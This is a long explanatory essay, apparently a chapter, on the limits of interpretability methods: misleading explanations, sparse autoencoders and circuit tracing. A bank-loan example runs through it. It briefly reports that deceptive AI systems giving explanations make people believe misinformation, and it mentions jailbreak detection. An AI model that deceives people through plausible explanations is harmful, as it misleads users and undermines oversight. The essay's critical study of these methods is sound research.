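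Explanations can also win specialists' trust by leaving out what would alarm them. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani designed misleading explanations that favoured factors users consider relevant and omitted those they consider problematic. In tests, these explanations won the trust of people with expertise in law and criminal justice.

An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still omit the factor behind them, because different factors often go together in the data. Suppose a bank's model denies all 200 applicants from one ethnic group and approves the other 800. If 190 of the 200 have rented their homes for less than two years, and only 10 of the 800 have, the rule "deny recent renters" reproduces 980 of the 1,000 decisions. The bank could truthfully advertise an explanation that matches its model 98% of the time and never mentions ethnicity. *Deceptive AI systems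 that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a related danger, that deceptive systems can strengthen people's belief in misinformation by giving explanations.

An explanation can mislead trained people even when its statements are true. In Kayser, Menzat and colleagues' *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right about 70% of the time. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much, but showing a heat map beside the text reduced this. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, explanations with a lot of correct medical information misled people into agreeing with it, and a doctor checking each sentence would have found few errors.

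In *Background Explanations Reduce Users' Over-reliance on AI*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues studied members of the public answering factual questions. Background information reduced their agreement with an AI's wrong answers from about 61% to 47%, but it also made them more confident in the judgements they got wrong.

### The missing experiment

In the AI experiments, people mostly saw explanations of particular items, such as a meal, a song or an X-ray. Readers of a popular account learn only that explanations exist. No published experiment appears to have tested whether news stories or company claims about interpretability make people trust an AI system more or follow its advice more often. None appears to have tested whether showing lay people feature or circuit findings has these effects either. The idea that popular accounts make people rely too much on AI is therefore an inference.

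The inference has several steps. A manager hears that researchers can see why models make their decisions, feels that models are well understood, trusts the bank's model more, and lets her staff check it less. Sloman and Rabb's experiments support the step from hearing that researchers understand models to feeling that models are understood. The nearest evidence for the step to trust is a 2023 experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people different things about a chatbot's motives before they used it. Those told it had caring motives rated the same chatbot as more trustworthy. The step from trusting the model to checking it less is the least certain, because how much people trust a system often differs from how much they rely on it.

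Popular accounts could also make people more careful. Some of the best-known interpretability stories make models look bad. In one, Claude wrote a convincing derivation of a wrong answer, and a manager who remembers that story might ask for more checks.

A fairly simple direct test would be to randomly assign loan officers to read one of four short articles. The first would announce that scientists can now see why AI makes its decisions, and the second would report the same research with its limits in the headline. The third would report that nobody understands these models. The fourth would be equally cheerful news about faster AI chips, to separate the effect of interpretability from that of good news in general. A few days later, the officers would all review the same applications with the same AI recommendations and no explanations. Researchers would record how often they accepted right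 and wrong recommendations and how long they spent on each file, and measure trust separately with a questionnaire.

This would take far more people than Eiband's 30. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in overreliance from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people if each person judges one wrong recommendation. For a rise from 40% to 45%, that is about 1,530 people per group. If each person judged ten wrong recommendations, and one person's answers had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, about 430 would be enough.

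The same officers could help test the effect of a picture from inside the model. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with both empty ones and none, which is easy to do with attribution graphs. Some officers would see the real graph for each application, some would see it with the labels shuffled, and the rest would see no graph. If the shuffled graphs raised acceptance as much as the real ones, the officers would be responding to the look of the evidence. Researchers could also offer managers two equally accurate models, mention interpretability in only one sales brochure, and record which model the managers choose and how much testing they ask for before signing.

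## How much of a decision do features explain?

A sales brochure for the bank's loan model might state that the model has a feature for fraud. Before anyone could write that, someone had to train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, pick one feature out of many thousands, read the texts that activated it most strongly and choose the label "fraud". A careful team would also have tested the label and switched the feature on and off. The buyer sees only the label and cannot tell which steps the team did well or skipped.

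### Choosing a dictionary

Before training begins, the team has to decide how many features the dictionary will hold. *Methodological disaster zone*, a text on Stanford University's website, calls each entry a "candidate feature direction". The word "candidate" is suitably cautious, because dictionaries of different sizes produce different candidates.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured the differences between larger and smaller dictionaries, mainly on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the smaller dictionary's copy of the activations improved, the new feature had added missing information. The copy got worse when the smaller dictionary already had that information, because it was then counted twice.

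Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Two dictionaries of the same size matched on 94% of features, so most of the gap comes from size. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, put the missing share at about a third. The share depends on which dictionaries are compared and how similar two features must be to count as a match. Leask and colleagues set that threshold by looking at their data.

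A larger dictionary can lack features that a smaller one has. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A large dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each combination, because the training penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are. It would then have a feature for "blue square" but no separate feature for "blue".

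Leask and colleagues found such blends by training a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, space and words starting with a capital E, among other things. The breakdowns are approximate, accounting for only about 55% of the variation in the features. But a language model asked to match features to their breakdowns picked the right one out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

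The percentages come from two fairly small models, studied without very large dictionaries, so they may not apply to a commercial model with millions of features. Still, an auditor with a small dictionary might find no feature for fraud in the loan model, while an auditor with a large one finds separate features for forged payslips and stolen identities in the same model.

### What the copy leaves out

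A dictionary can describe only the part of the activations that it manages to copy. Researchers usually report the quality of the copy as explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²) / (average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²)

As before, *a* is the activation pattern and *â* is its copy; *ā* is the average pattern. A perfect copy scores 1, and a dictionary that always produces the average pattern scores 0.

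A dictionary can score well without having found the right features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, if there are any, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 invented features. About 20 were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with a dictionary of exactly the right size. All four scored 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

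When every feature was equally common, the best type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, although another type recovered three out of 3,200. When some features were more common than others, the autoencoders found the common ones and missed the rare ones, since a rare feature contributes little to the average error. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features than the ones tested here. But fraud is rare, so a dictionary trained on ordinary text will probably be weakest at finding the features a bank needs to detect it.

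Some figures still in circulation on how much dictionaries leave out describe older dictionaries. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the dictionary's copy usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq thought outsiders missed this because papers reported "loss recovered", which compares the damage done by the copy with the damage done by wiping out the layer. In a commenter's example, the model's prediction error is 2 normally, 3 with the copy and 13 with the layer wiped out. The copy has "recovered" 10 of 11 points, or 91%, even though a language model with an error of 3 is much worse than one with an error of 2.

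Dictionaries have improved since then. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer designs copy activations more accurately with the same number of active features, and disrupt the model's predictions less. It also warns that better copies may not make the features more useful. Another design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, has reduced both the blending that produced the "blue square" feature and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. For example, if a "forged payslip" feature has absorbed cases from a "fraud" feature, the "fraud" feature may not activate on forms with forged payslips. These faults have not disappeared. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still reported redundant features and features with several hidden meanings.

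### Writing the label

A language model now often writes a feature's label after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Another model then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active.

A feature's strongest activations are not typical. One feature might be most active on news reports of fraud trials, and weakly active on thousands of texts about insurance, passwords and tax. Someone who reads only the 20 texts that activate it most will label it "fraud", and may then apply that label to a loan form on which the feature is barely active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, list the difficulty of interpreting weak activations among the known flaws of sparse autoencoders. They also suggest typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, where the features that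 activate often have no clear explanation.

An average interpretability score can also hide how many of the features active in a single decision are unclear. Researchers commonly average over all the features in a dictionary, counting each one equally. Suppose a dictionary has 950 clear features, each active on 2% of loan forms, and 50 unclear ones, each active on 60%. The researchers can report that 95% of features are clear, but a typical form has 19 clear features and 30 unclear ones active, so most of the features an auditor sees on it are unclear. Smith and colleagues therefore looked into weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

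A label based on what activates part of a model can also miss what that part does. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel author already had an automated description. According to Shone and Dunlap, that description did not mention John because it covered only the texts that activated the neuron.

### Models that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The scanner produces so many measurements that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

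*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers have the same problem in a worse form. It describes a test on a copy of the language model BERT with random parameters, which had learned nothing about language. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe had some success in telling positive reviews from negative ones. The usual statistical correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. Without such a correction, an auditor who compared 73,728 features with past fraud cases at the usual 5% threshold could expect about 3,700 to appear related to fraud by chance.

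Other false findings survive the correction because they are well above chance, even though the same method produces results at least as strong in a random network. This happens with sparse autoencoders, among other methods. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores for feature labels are much the same for a trained language model as for one with random parameters. A likely reason is that a random network still produces different activations for different words. A sparse autoencoder trained on those activations can learn a feature for the word "fraud", and a labeler will describe it correctly, even though the network doesn't use it.

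A good label score is weak evidence on its own, but the features of trained models can still be meaningful. Smith and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders, think the method finds far more structure than chance would produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and reporting how much stronger the result is in the real one. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

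Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained sparse autoencoders on real activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 but kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the copy | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
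| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one partly random version, each feature's direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The feature could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction worth learning, whereas two random directions in a Gemma layer typically have a similarity of around 0.02. These features could therefore learn a good deal, which makes the near-tie less damning than it first looks. But versions with one half of the autoencoder completely frozen also stayed competitive. A vendor who quotes an interpretability score of 0.90 should also be able to report what a partly random dictionary scored.

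### Detecting harmful requests

If features capture the concepts a model uses, they should help detect those concepts. In 2025 Smith and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a problem similar to fraud detection. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples from a version of Gemma 2. Some examples contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, and others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

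The team compared features from a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent. The probe had an advantage on familiar examples because it learned from labelled ones, while the autoencoder was trained without labels. The team had hoped that features would do better on unfamiliar examples, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

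A linear probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect on both the training examples and new jailbreaks. A detector that used the single best dictionary feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training the dictionary on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse on new examples when it used the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

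Smith and colleagues don't know why. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the dictionary correctly had no feature for it and the probe was combining many other features. Or the model may have the concept and the dictionary failed to learn it. The one good use they found for features was revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Correcting these differences also helped the probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the sparse autoencoders. Partly because of these results, the team made improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

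Single neurons have a similar record when used as detectors. Shone and Dunlap report in the second part of their work that neurons were generally better at finding harmful text than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A bank that only wants to catch fraud would probably do best to train a classifier on its own past cases.

### Turning a feature up

Researchers intervene on a feature to test whether the model uses it. But most of the memorable demonstrations, such as Claude's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge or the Bank of England researchers' 40-fold magnification, set features to strengths that never occur naturally. To learn what a feature does on an ordinary form, researchers have to remove it or change it within the range that ordinary forms produce.

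Even an intervention at a natural strength may work for a reason other than the one being tested. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues changed a model's activations along the direction that seemed to carry a particular feature and got the expected change in behaviour. They then got the same change from a direction at right angles to it, so the original test had not shown that the behaviour depended on that feature. The bottom row of Korznikov's results provides similar evidence, since partly random dictionaries were as good as trained ones for making targeted changes.

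Lin and Liu argue that researchers seldom state the assumptions needed for such a test to count as evidence of a cause. For sparse autoencoders, two such assumptions are that the dictionary contains the units the model actually uses and that it leaves out nothing important. Leask's results count against both. Lin and Liu examined ten papers chosen to represent different methods. None had a section setting out its assumptions, and five presented a score as if it were causal evidence. Their larger check of 30 papers adds little because it relied on titles and abstracts, where few people would list assumptions.

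### Neurons without a dictionary

Many of these problems come from studying a second model in place of the original. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire published the technical results behind Cammarata's October essay. They studied the original model's own neurons, so they didn't rely on a copy that could leave something out.

Researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each word, or piece of a word, to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. For every word, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range. If weak activations hardly affect the output, it matters less that labels based on the strongest activations don't describe them.

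Tigges and colleagues then traced what each neuron responded to and what later parts of the model did with its output. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others. A few had an extra function that rarely came up. For example, a neuron for Colorado was occasionally involved with tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested in three ways. Using only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons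 more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces.

The 73% is the most impressive of these because it measures whether the description captures something the model depends on. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds. Random text is usually about something else, so a description as broad as "finance" might do well for a neuron that is about missed repayments. The 95% is also harder to use because activations are rare. If it applies equally to passages that activate the neuron and passages that don't, and one passage in 100 activates it, then out of 10,000 passages the description will correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495. About five out of six of the passages it picks out will be false alarms.

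The paper drew two detailed replies within three weeks. inneratom-ai pointed out that the sparsity figures came from a single model, and that Goodfire had left intact the model's shared expert, which processes every word. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. Because 12% is still a small share, the correction weakens Goodfire's result but doesn't overturn it.

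inneratom-ai also suspected that some of the tidiness comes from the way such models sort words before the neurons see them. A neuron that receives only words about money will look like a specialist in money. In two other models of this type, sorting the same words with a standard statistical method made neurons look almost as specialised as the model's own sorting did. Nobody has yet run that check on the model Goodfire used, where the sorting depends much less on which word is involved.

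The other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), praised the work and asked which texts it was based on. People want interpretability most for unfamiliar situations, so the author would like to see the methods tried on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For a loan model, that would mean giving two groups of people the same forms, giving only one group descriptions of the active neurons, and comparing how accurately each group predicts the model's decisions. Goodfire's published tests measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activity, but not how well it predicts a decision.

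An average rise of 2.9% in prediction error is also a poor guide to any single decision, because it is averaged over a large number of words, most of them easy to predict. The loan model's answer is one word, and a change that barely affects the average could give a borderline applicant a different answer.

### "The model has a feature for fraud"

Someone who is refused a loan and then reads in the vendor's brochure that the model has a feature for fraud may well conclude that the model classified her as a fraudster. She could be wrong even if the feature really is active on texts about fraud. If the bank's application form warns that giving false information is fraud, the feature would be active on every form, including those of everyone who got a loan. It would also be active if she had written "fraud investigator" under "occupation".

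The feature could also be active because something about her application looked suspicious, yet have little effect on the result. Suppose her margin between "approve" and "deny" was −1, where a negative margin means denial. The feature was active at a strength of 2, and each unit of strength lowered the margin by 0.1. Switching it off would raise the margin to −0.8, and the model would still refuse her. If the vendor turned the feature up to 80, 40 times its natural strength, and the effect stayed proportional, it would lower the margin by 8 and turn almost any approval into a denial. That would make a striking sales demonstration, but it wouldn't be evidence of why the model refused her.

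If switching the feature off at its natural strength had raised the applicant's margin from −1 to +0.3, the bank could fairly conclude that the feature had made the difference between refusal and approval. It would still need to find out what on her form the feature had responded to. Perhaps she had just moved house, and her address did not match the one on her payslip. A letter giving the reason as "suspected fraud" would repeat the feature's label accurately, but it would also accuse her of a crime. If the letter mentioned the two addresses instead, she could send in her new tenancy agreement.

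## How much of a decision do circuits explain?

An attribution graph should show what activated a feature and what the feature then affected, which a label such as "suspected fraud" doesn't show. For the applicant with two addresses, the graph might run from the addresses on her form and her payslip to "mismatched addresses", then to "suspected fraud", and then to "deny". The bank could print that diagram in its letter to her. How much it would explain depends on how researchers make such graphs and whether another team would have drawn a different one.

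### Making an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method. Inside a language model, attention layers move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons process the information at each word. The researchers first train a more readable substitute for the blocks of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a small fraction of its features at a time, but it learns to predict the neurons' outputs from their inputs instead of copying activations. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active for each word or piece of a word.

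In tests on a small 18-layer model, the substitute on its own chose the same next word as the original for only half of the prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt they study by copying the original's attention patterns and adding error terms wherever the substitute's activations differ from the original's. The corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. A vendor could truthfully advertise this, but the match depends on the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

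The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature influenced each later one. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is

*a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of its connection to *t* on that prompt. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. Suppose "suspected fraud" receives 1.5 from "mismatched addresses", 0.4 from "new bank account" and 0.6 from error terms. Its total input is 2.5, and almost a quarter of that has no interpretation.

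Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program prunes it, keeping the parts that most influence the output. Most of the graph's nodes are features active at a particular word. The usual setting removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Ameisen and colleagues also score graphs for completeness, the share of the input to the important nodes that a graph accounts for. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, while one with 27 nodes, small enough to take in at a glance, scored 0.58.

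Researchers then group related nodes by hand and name the groups. For example, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and combining them makes sense if only the word's first letter matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Two careful people could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph.

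So far, the graph describes the substitute model. To find out whether the original model works the same way, the researchers suppress a group of features there and check whether later groups and the output change as predicted. They choose the labels and groups before they see the results, which makes the test more convincing. However, they usually set features to the negative of their normal strength instead of switching them off, and they pick the layers where this has the largest effect. The test can confirm that a group matters, but it is weaker evidence of how much the group contributed at its normal strength.

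### Tracing a medical answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude answered "visual disturbances". The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the answer was sensible because visual disturbances can be a sign of a severe case.

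In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms led to features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy influenced these most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features led to features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine, which were Claude's two most likely answers. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

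When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off too. Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features drove this answer, and it would be much more informative to a doctor than knowing only that the model has a feature for preeclampsia. Lindsey and colleagues caution that one brief case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

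They also report a case in which the graph explained less. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, mild shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. The question is excellent because it helps distinguish heart failure from an acute heart problem. But the features for the acute problem received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers could not tell whether Claude was weighing the two diagnoses or responding to something else, such as the danger of the acute one. A hospital that showed its doctors the preeclampsia diagram could leave them thinking that every answer comes with one as clear.

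Even the simplest examples are more complicated in full. In Amodei's example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the full graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass "Texas", so Claude worked out the answer and used a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the output for almost every prompt they studied.

### What the graphs leave out

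Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts themselves, and most prompts in the paper are shorter than a loan form, so the estimate can't be used as the chance that a bank could explain a given loan decision.

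Some of the failures would matter a great deal to a bank. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced the answer back to the letter "B" beside the correct option, but did not show how Claude knew that the option was correct. That step depended on attention, which the method copies from the original model without explaining it. If a bank asked its model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) deny", the graph might also fail to show why the model chose one over the other, which is what the applicant would want to know.

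In another example, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd capitals and misspellings. Claude refused, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms. The substitute handles unusual inputs poorly because it learned from ordinary text. At a bank, such inputs might include forms from people with unusual jobs or complicated finances, who may have the best reason to ask for an explanation.

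A standard graph also shows only active features. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and switch off when it recognises a familiar subject. To explain why Claude answered, a researcher needs to know which features were inactive and what suppressed them. Similarly, a model might deny a loan because nothing on the form activated "stable employment", and the graph would not show that absence unless someone thought to look for it.

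Long chains of arrows in a circuit diagram are less reliable than short ones. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the corrected substitute were reasonably similar to those in the original model, but the differences grew quickly over later layers.

The method can still be useful for finding things despite these limits. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations have replicated and extended it, according to Neuronpedia. But Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating its readiness for safety audits, because there is a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that mattered. A graph that shows no problem is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing nothing wrong.

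### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

More than one graph can pass every test. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the country that goes with Copenhagen, as Croatia goes with Zagreb. One kind of substitute model produced a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer kind collapsed them into the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the original model takes.

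Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one on the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A bank might use the same function to flag a form when only one of two documents, a payslip and a bank statement, shows the applicant's new address. One way to compute it is to check that at least one document shows the new address and that they don't both show it. Another is to check whether only the payslip shows it, then whether only the bank statement does, and flag the form if either is true. Both procedures flag the same forms through different steps.

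The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each of what their neurons were computing, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

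The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once, up to four, reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models because they use the same parts for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not behave like their toy models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should have to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

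### Would another analyst find the same circuit?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on a real language model, GPT-2 Small, would give a regulator compatible accounts. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers have studied this task for years, so circuit methods ought to do well on it.

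Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- how to score the importance of connections
- what to put in place of a part's activations when removing it
- which altered sentences supply the replacements
- how to measure whether the circuit works
- how large the circuit may be
- which version of the prompts to use
- which examples the program samples

Every setting came from published software. One of the scoring methods crashed, leaving 15,840 analyses. In just over half of these, no circuit met the size rule, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a simple statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement gave the part of the model where the behaviour was mainly located and how widely it was spread.

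| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, spread over many parts. The next most common placed it in a few parts of the late layers. The chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements is

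1 − Σ *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of analyses and *n*꜀ is the number that gave statement *c*. This came to 73.2%. If the analyses had been spread evenly over all nine statements, it would have been about 89%.

Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits. In 2,492 of the analyses, the circuit had just 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and in 2,067 it had 10,000. Analysts using such different sizes would hardly be answering the same question. The choice of how to measure success affected the statement most, but 59.4% of pairs would still have disagreed if everyone had used the same measure. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1% of pairs. That is the fairer measure of disagreement about location, and it is still high for evidence that a company might file with a regulator.

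The smallest circuits also barely worked. They picked the right one of two names about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, so a careful auditor would have rejected many of them. Mahale also counted every combination of settings equally, while real analysts tend to copy one another's settings, so 73% is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree. At equal size, circuits from the analyses disagreed less often than random ones, 27.5% of the time compared with 42.3%, so the methods had found something real about the model.

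Mahale also tried statements meant for the person affected by a decision, about which part of the input mattered. A rejected applicant, for example, would want to know this about her form. Even the simplest version of these statements, with only two possible answers, differed in 39.5% of pairs. But the result comes from one small model and one task. The circuits were also made of whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, and they describe a general behaviour. Nobody has run the same test on attribution graphs of single decisions. A repeat on a second model is planned.

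Analysts can also disagree about whether two circuits match. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to write the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.666, about what two lists would score if they shared eight of their ten heads.

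However, many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same models and circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head per comparison. A popular account of the original figure could have reported that two very different models think alike, when most of the similarity came from how the heads were numbered.

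### When different circuits are compatible

Two circuits can differ without contradicting each other. One analyst might describe which layers a decision depends on, while another describes which concepts it depends on. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now studies models at several levels of abstraction. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations at different levels can all be true, but they deliberately kept the level and purpose the same, so their explanations do conflict.

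One practical defence of circuit explanations is that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Similarly, physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make identical predictions, and engineers can build a bridge without choosing between them. An explanation that meets this standard may be enough for monitoring a model, but it is less help to an applicant who has asked which principles were actually applied to her data.

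Some differences between circuits may come from the search program and not from the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections, but the connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Someone comparing only the diagrams would probably miss this and conclude that the models handle rare words differently.

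Makou and colleagues think that when several connections can do the same job, a small difference in the input leads the program to keep one and drop another. They also ran the tests on models they had trained to use two different rules, and the tests did detect a difference. This makes it less likely that the tests were too weak to find one in the copying task.

Mahale argues that this defence does not cover the GPT-2 circuits. Two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would agree on 58% of them by chance, including prompts that both get wrong. Mahale's circuits agreed on about 60%, and a statistic that removes chance agreement gave 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits made their mistakes on different sentences, so they were not interchangeable. Both findings could be correct, because Makou and colleagues changed only the input words, while Mahale also changed the method.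 Showing that two circuits are equivalent requires running them on the same prompts.

Interventions can rule out some rival explanations. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered the question about Dallas with "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Having memorised "Austin" would not explain that change, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Sheng and Fu removed the parts that their circuits used only for proofs combining several rules. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed above 99%. Those parts therefore had a specific role, even if another analyst would have drawn the circuit differently.

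An intervention can rule out an explanation only if that explanation predicts a result different from the one observed. Lin and Liu put the point briefly: "Validation is not identification." All 159 of the matches that Méloux and colleagues found in the XOR network predicted the result of every intervention perfectly, so more tests of the same kind would not have distinguished between them.

How accurate a circuit looks also depends on how strictly it is tested. Many researchers test a circuit while leaving in place every outgoing connection from its parts, even those outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this could make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than when they kept only its own connections. A buyer who hears that a circuit "reproduces 95% of the model's behaviour" needs to know which test the vendor used.

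### One diagram for one decision

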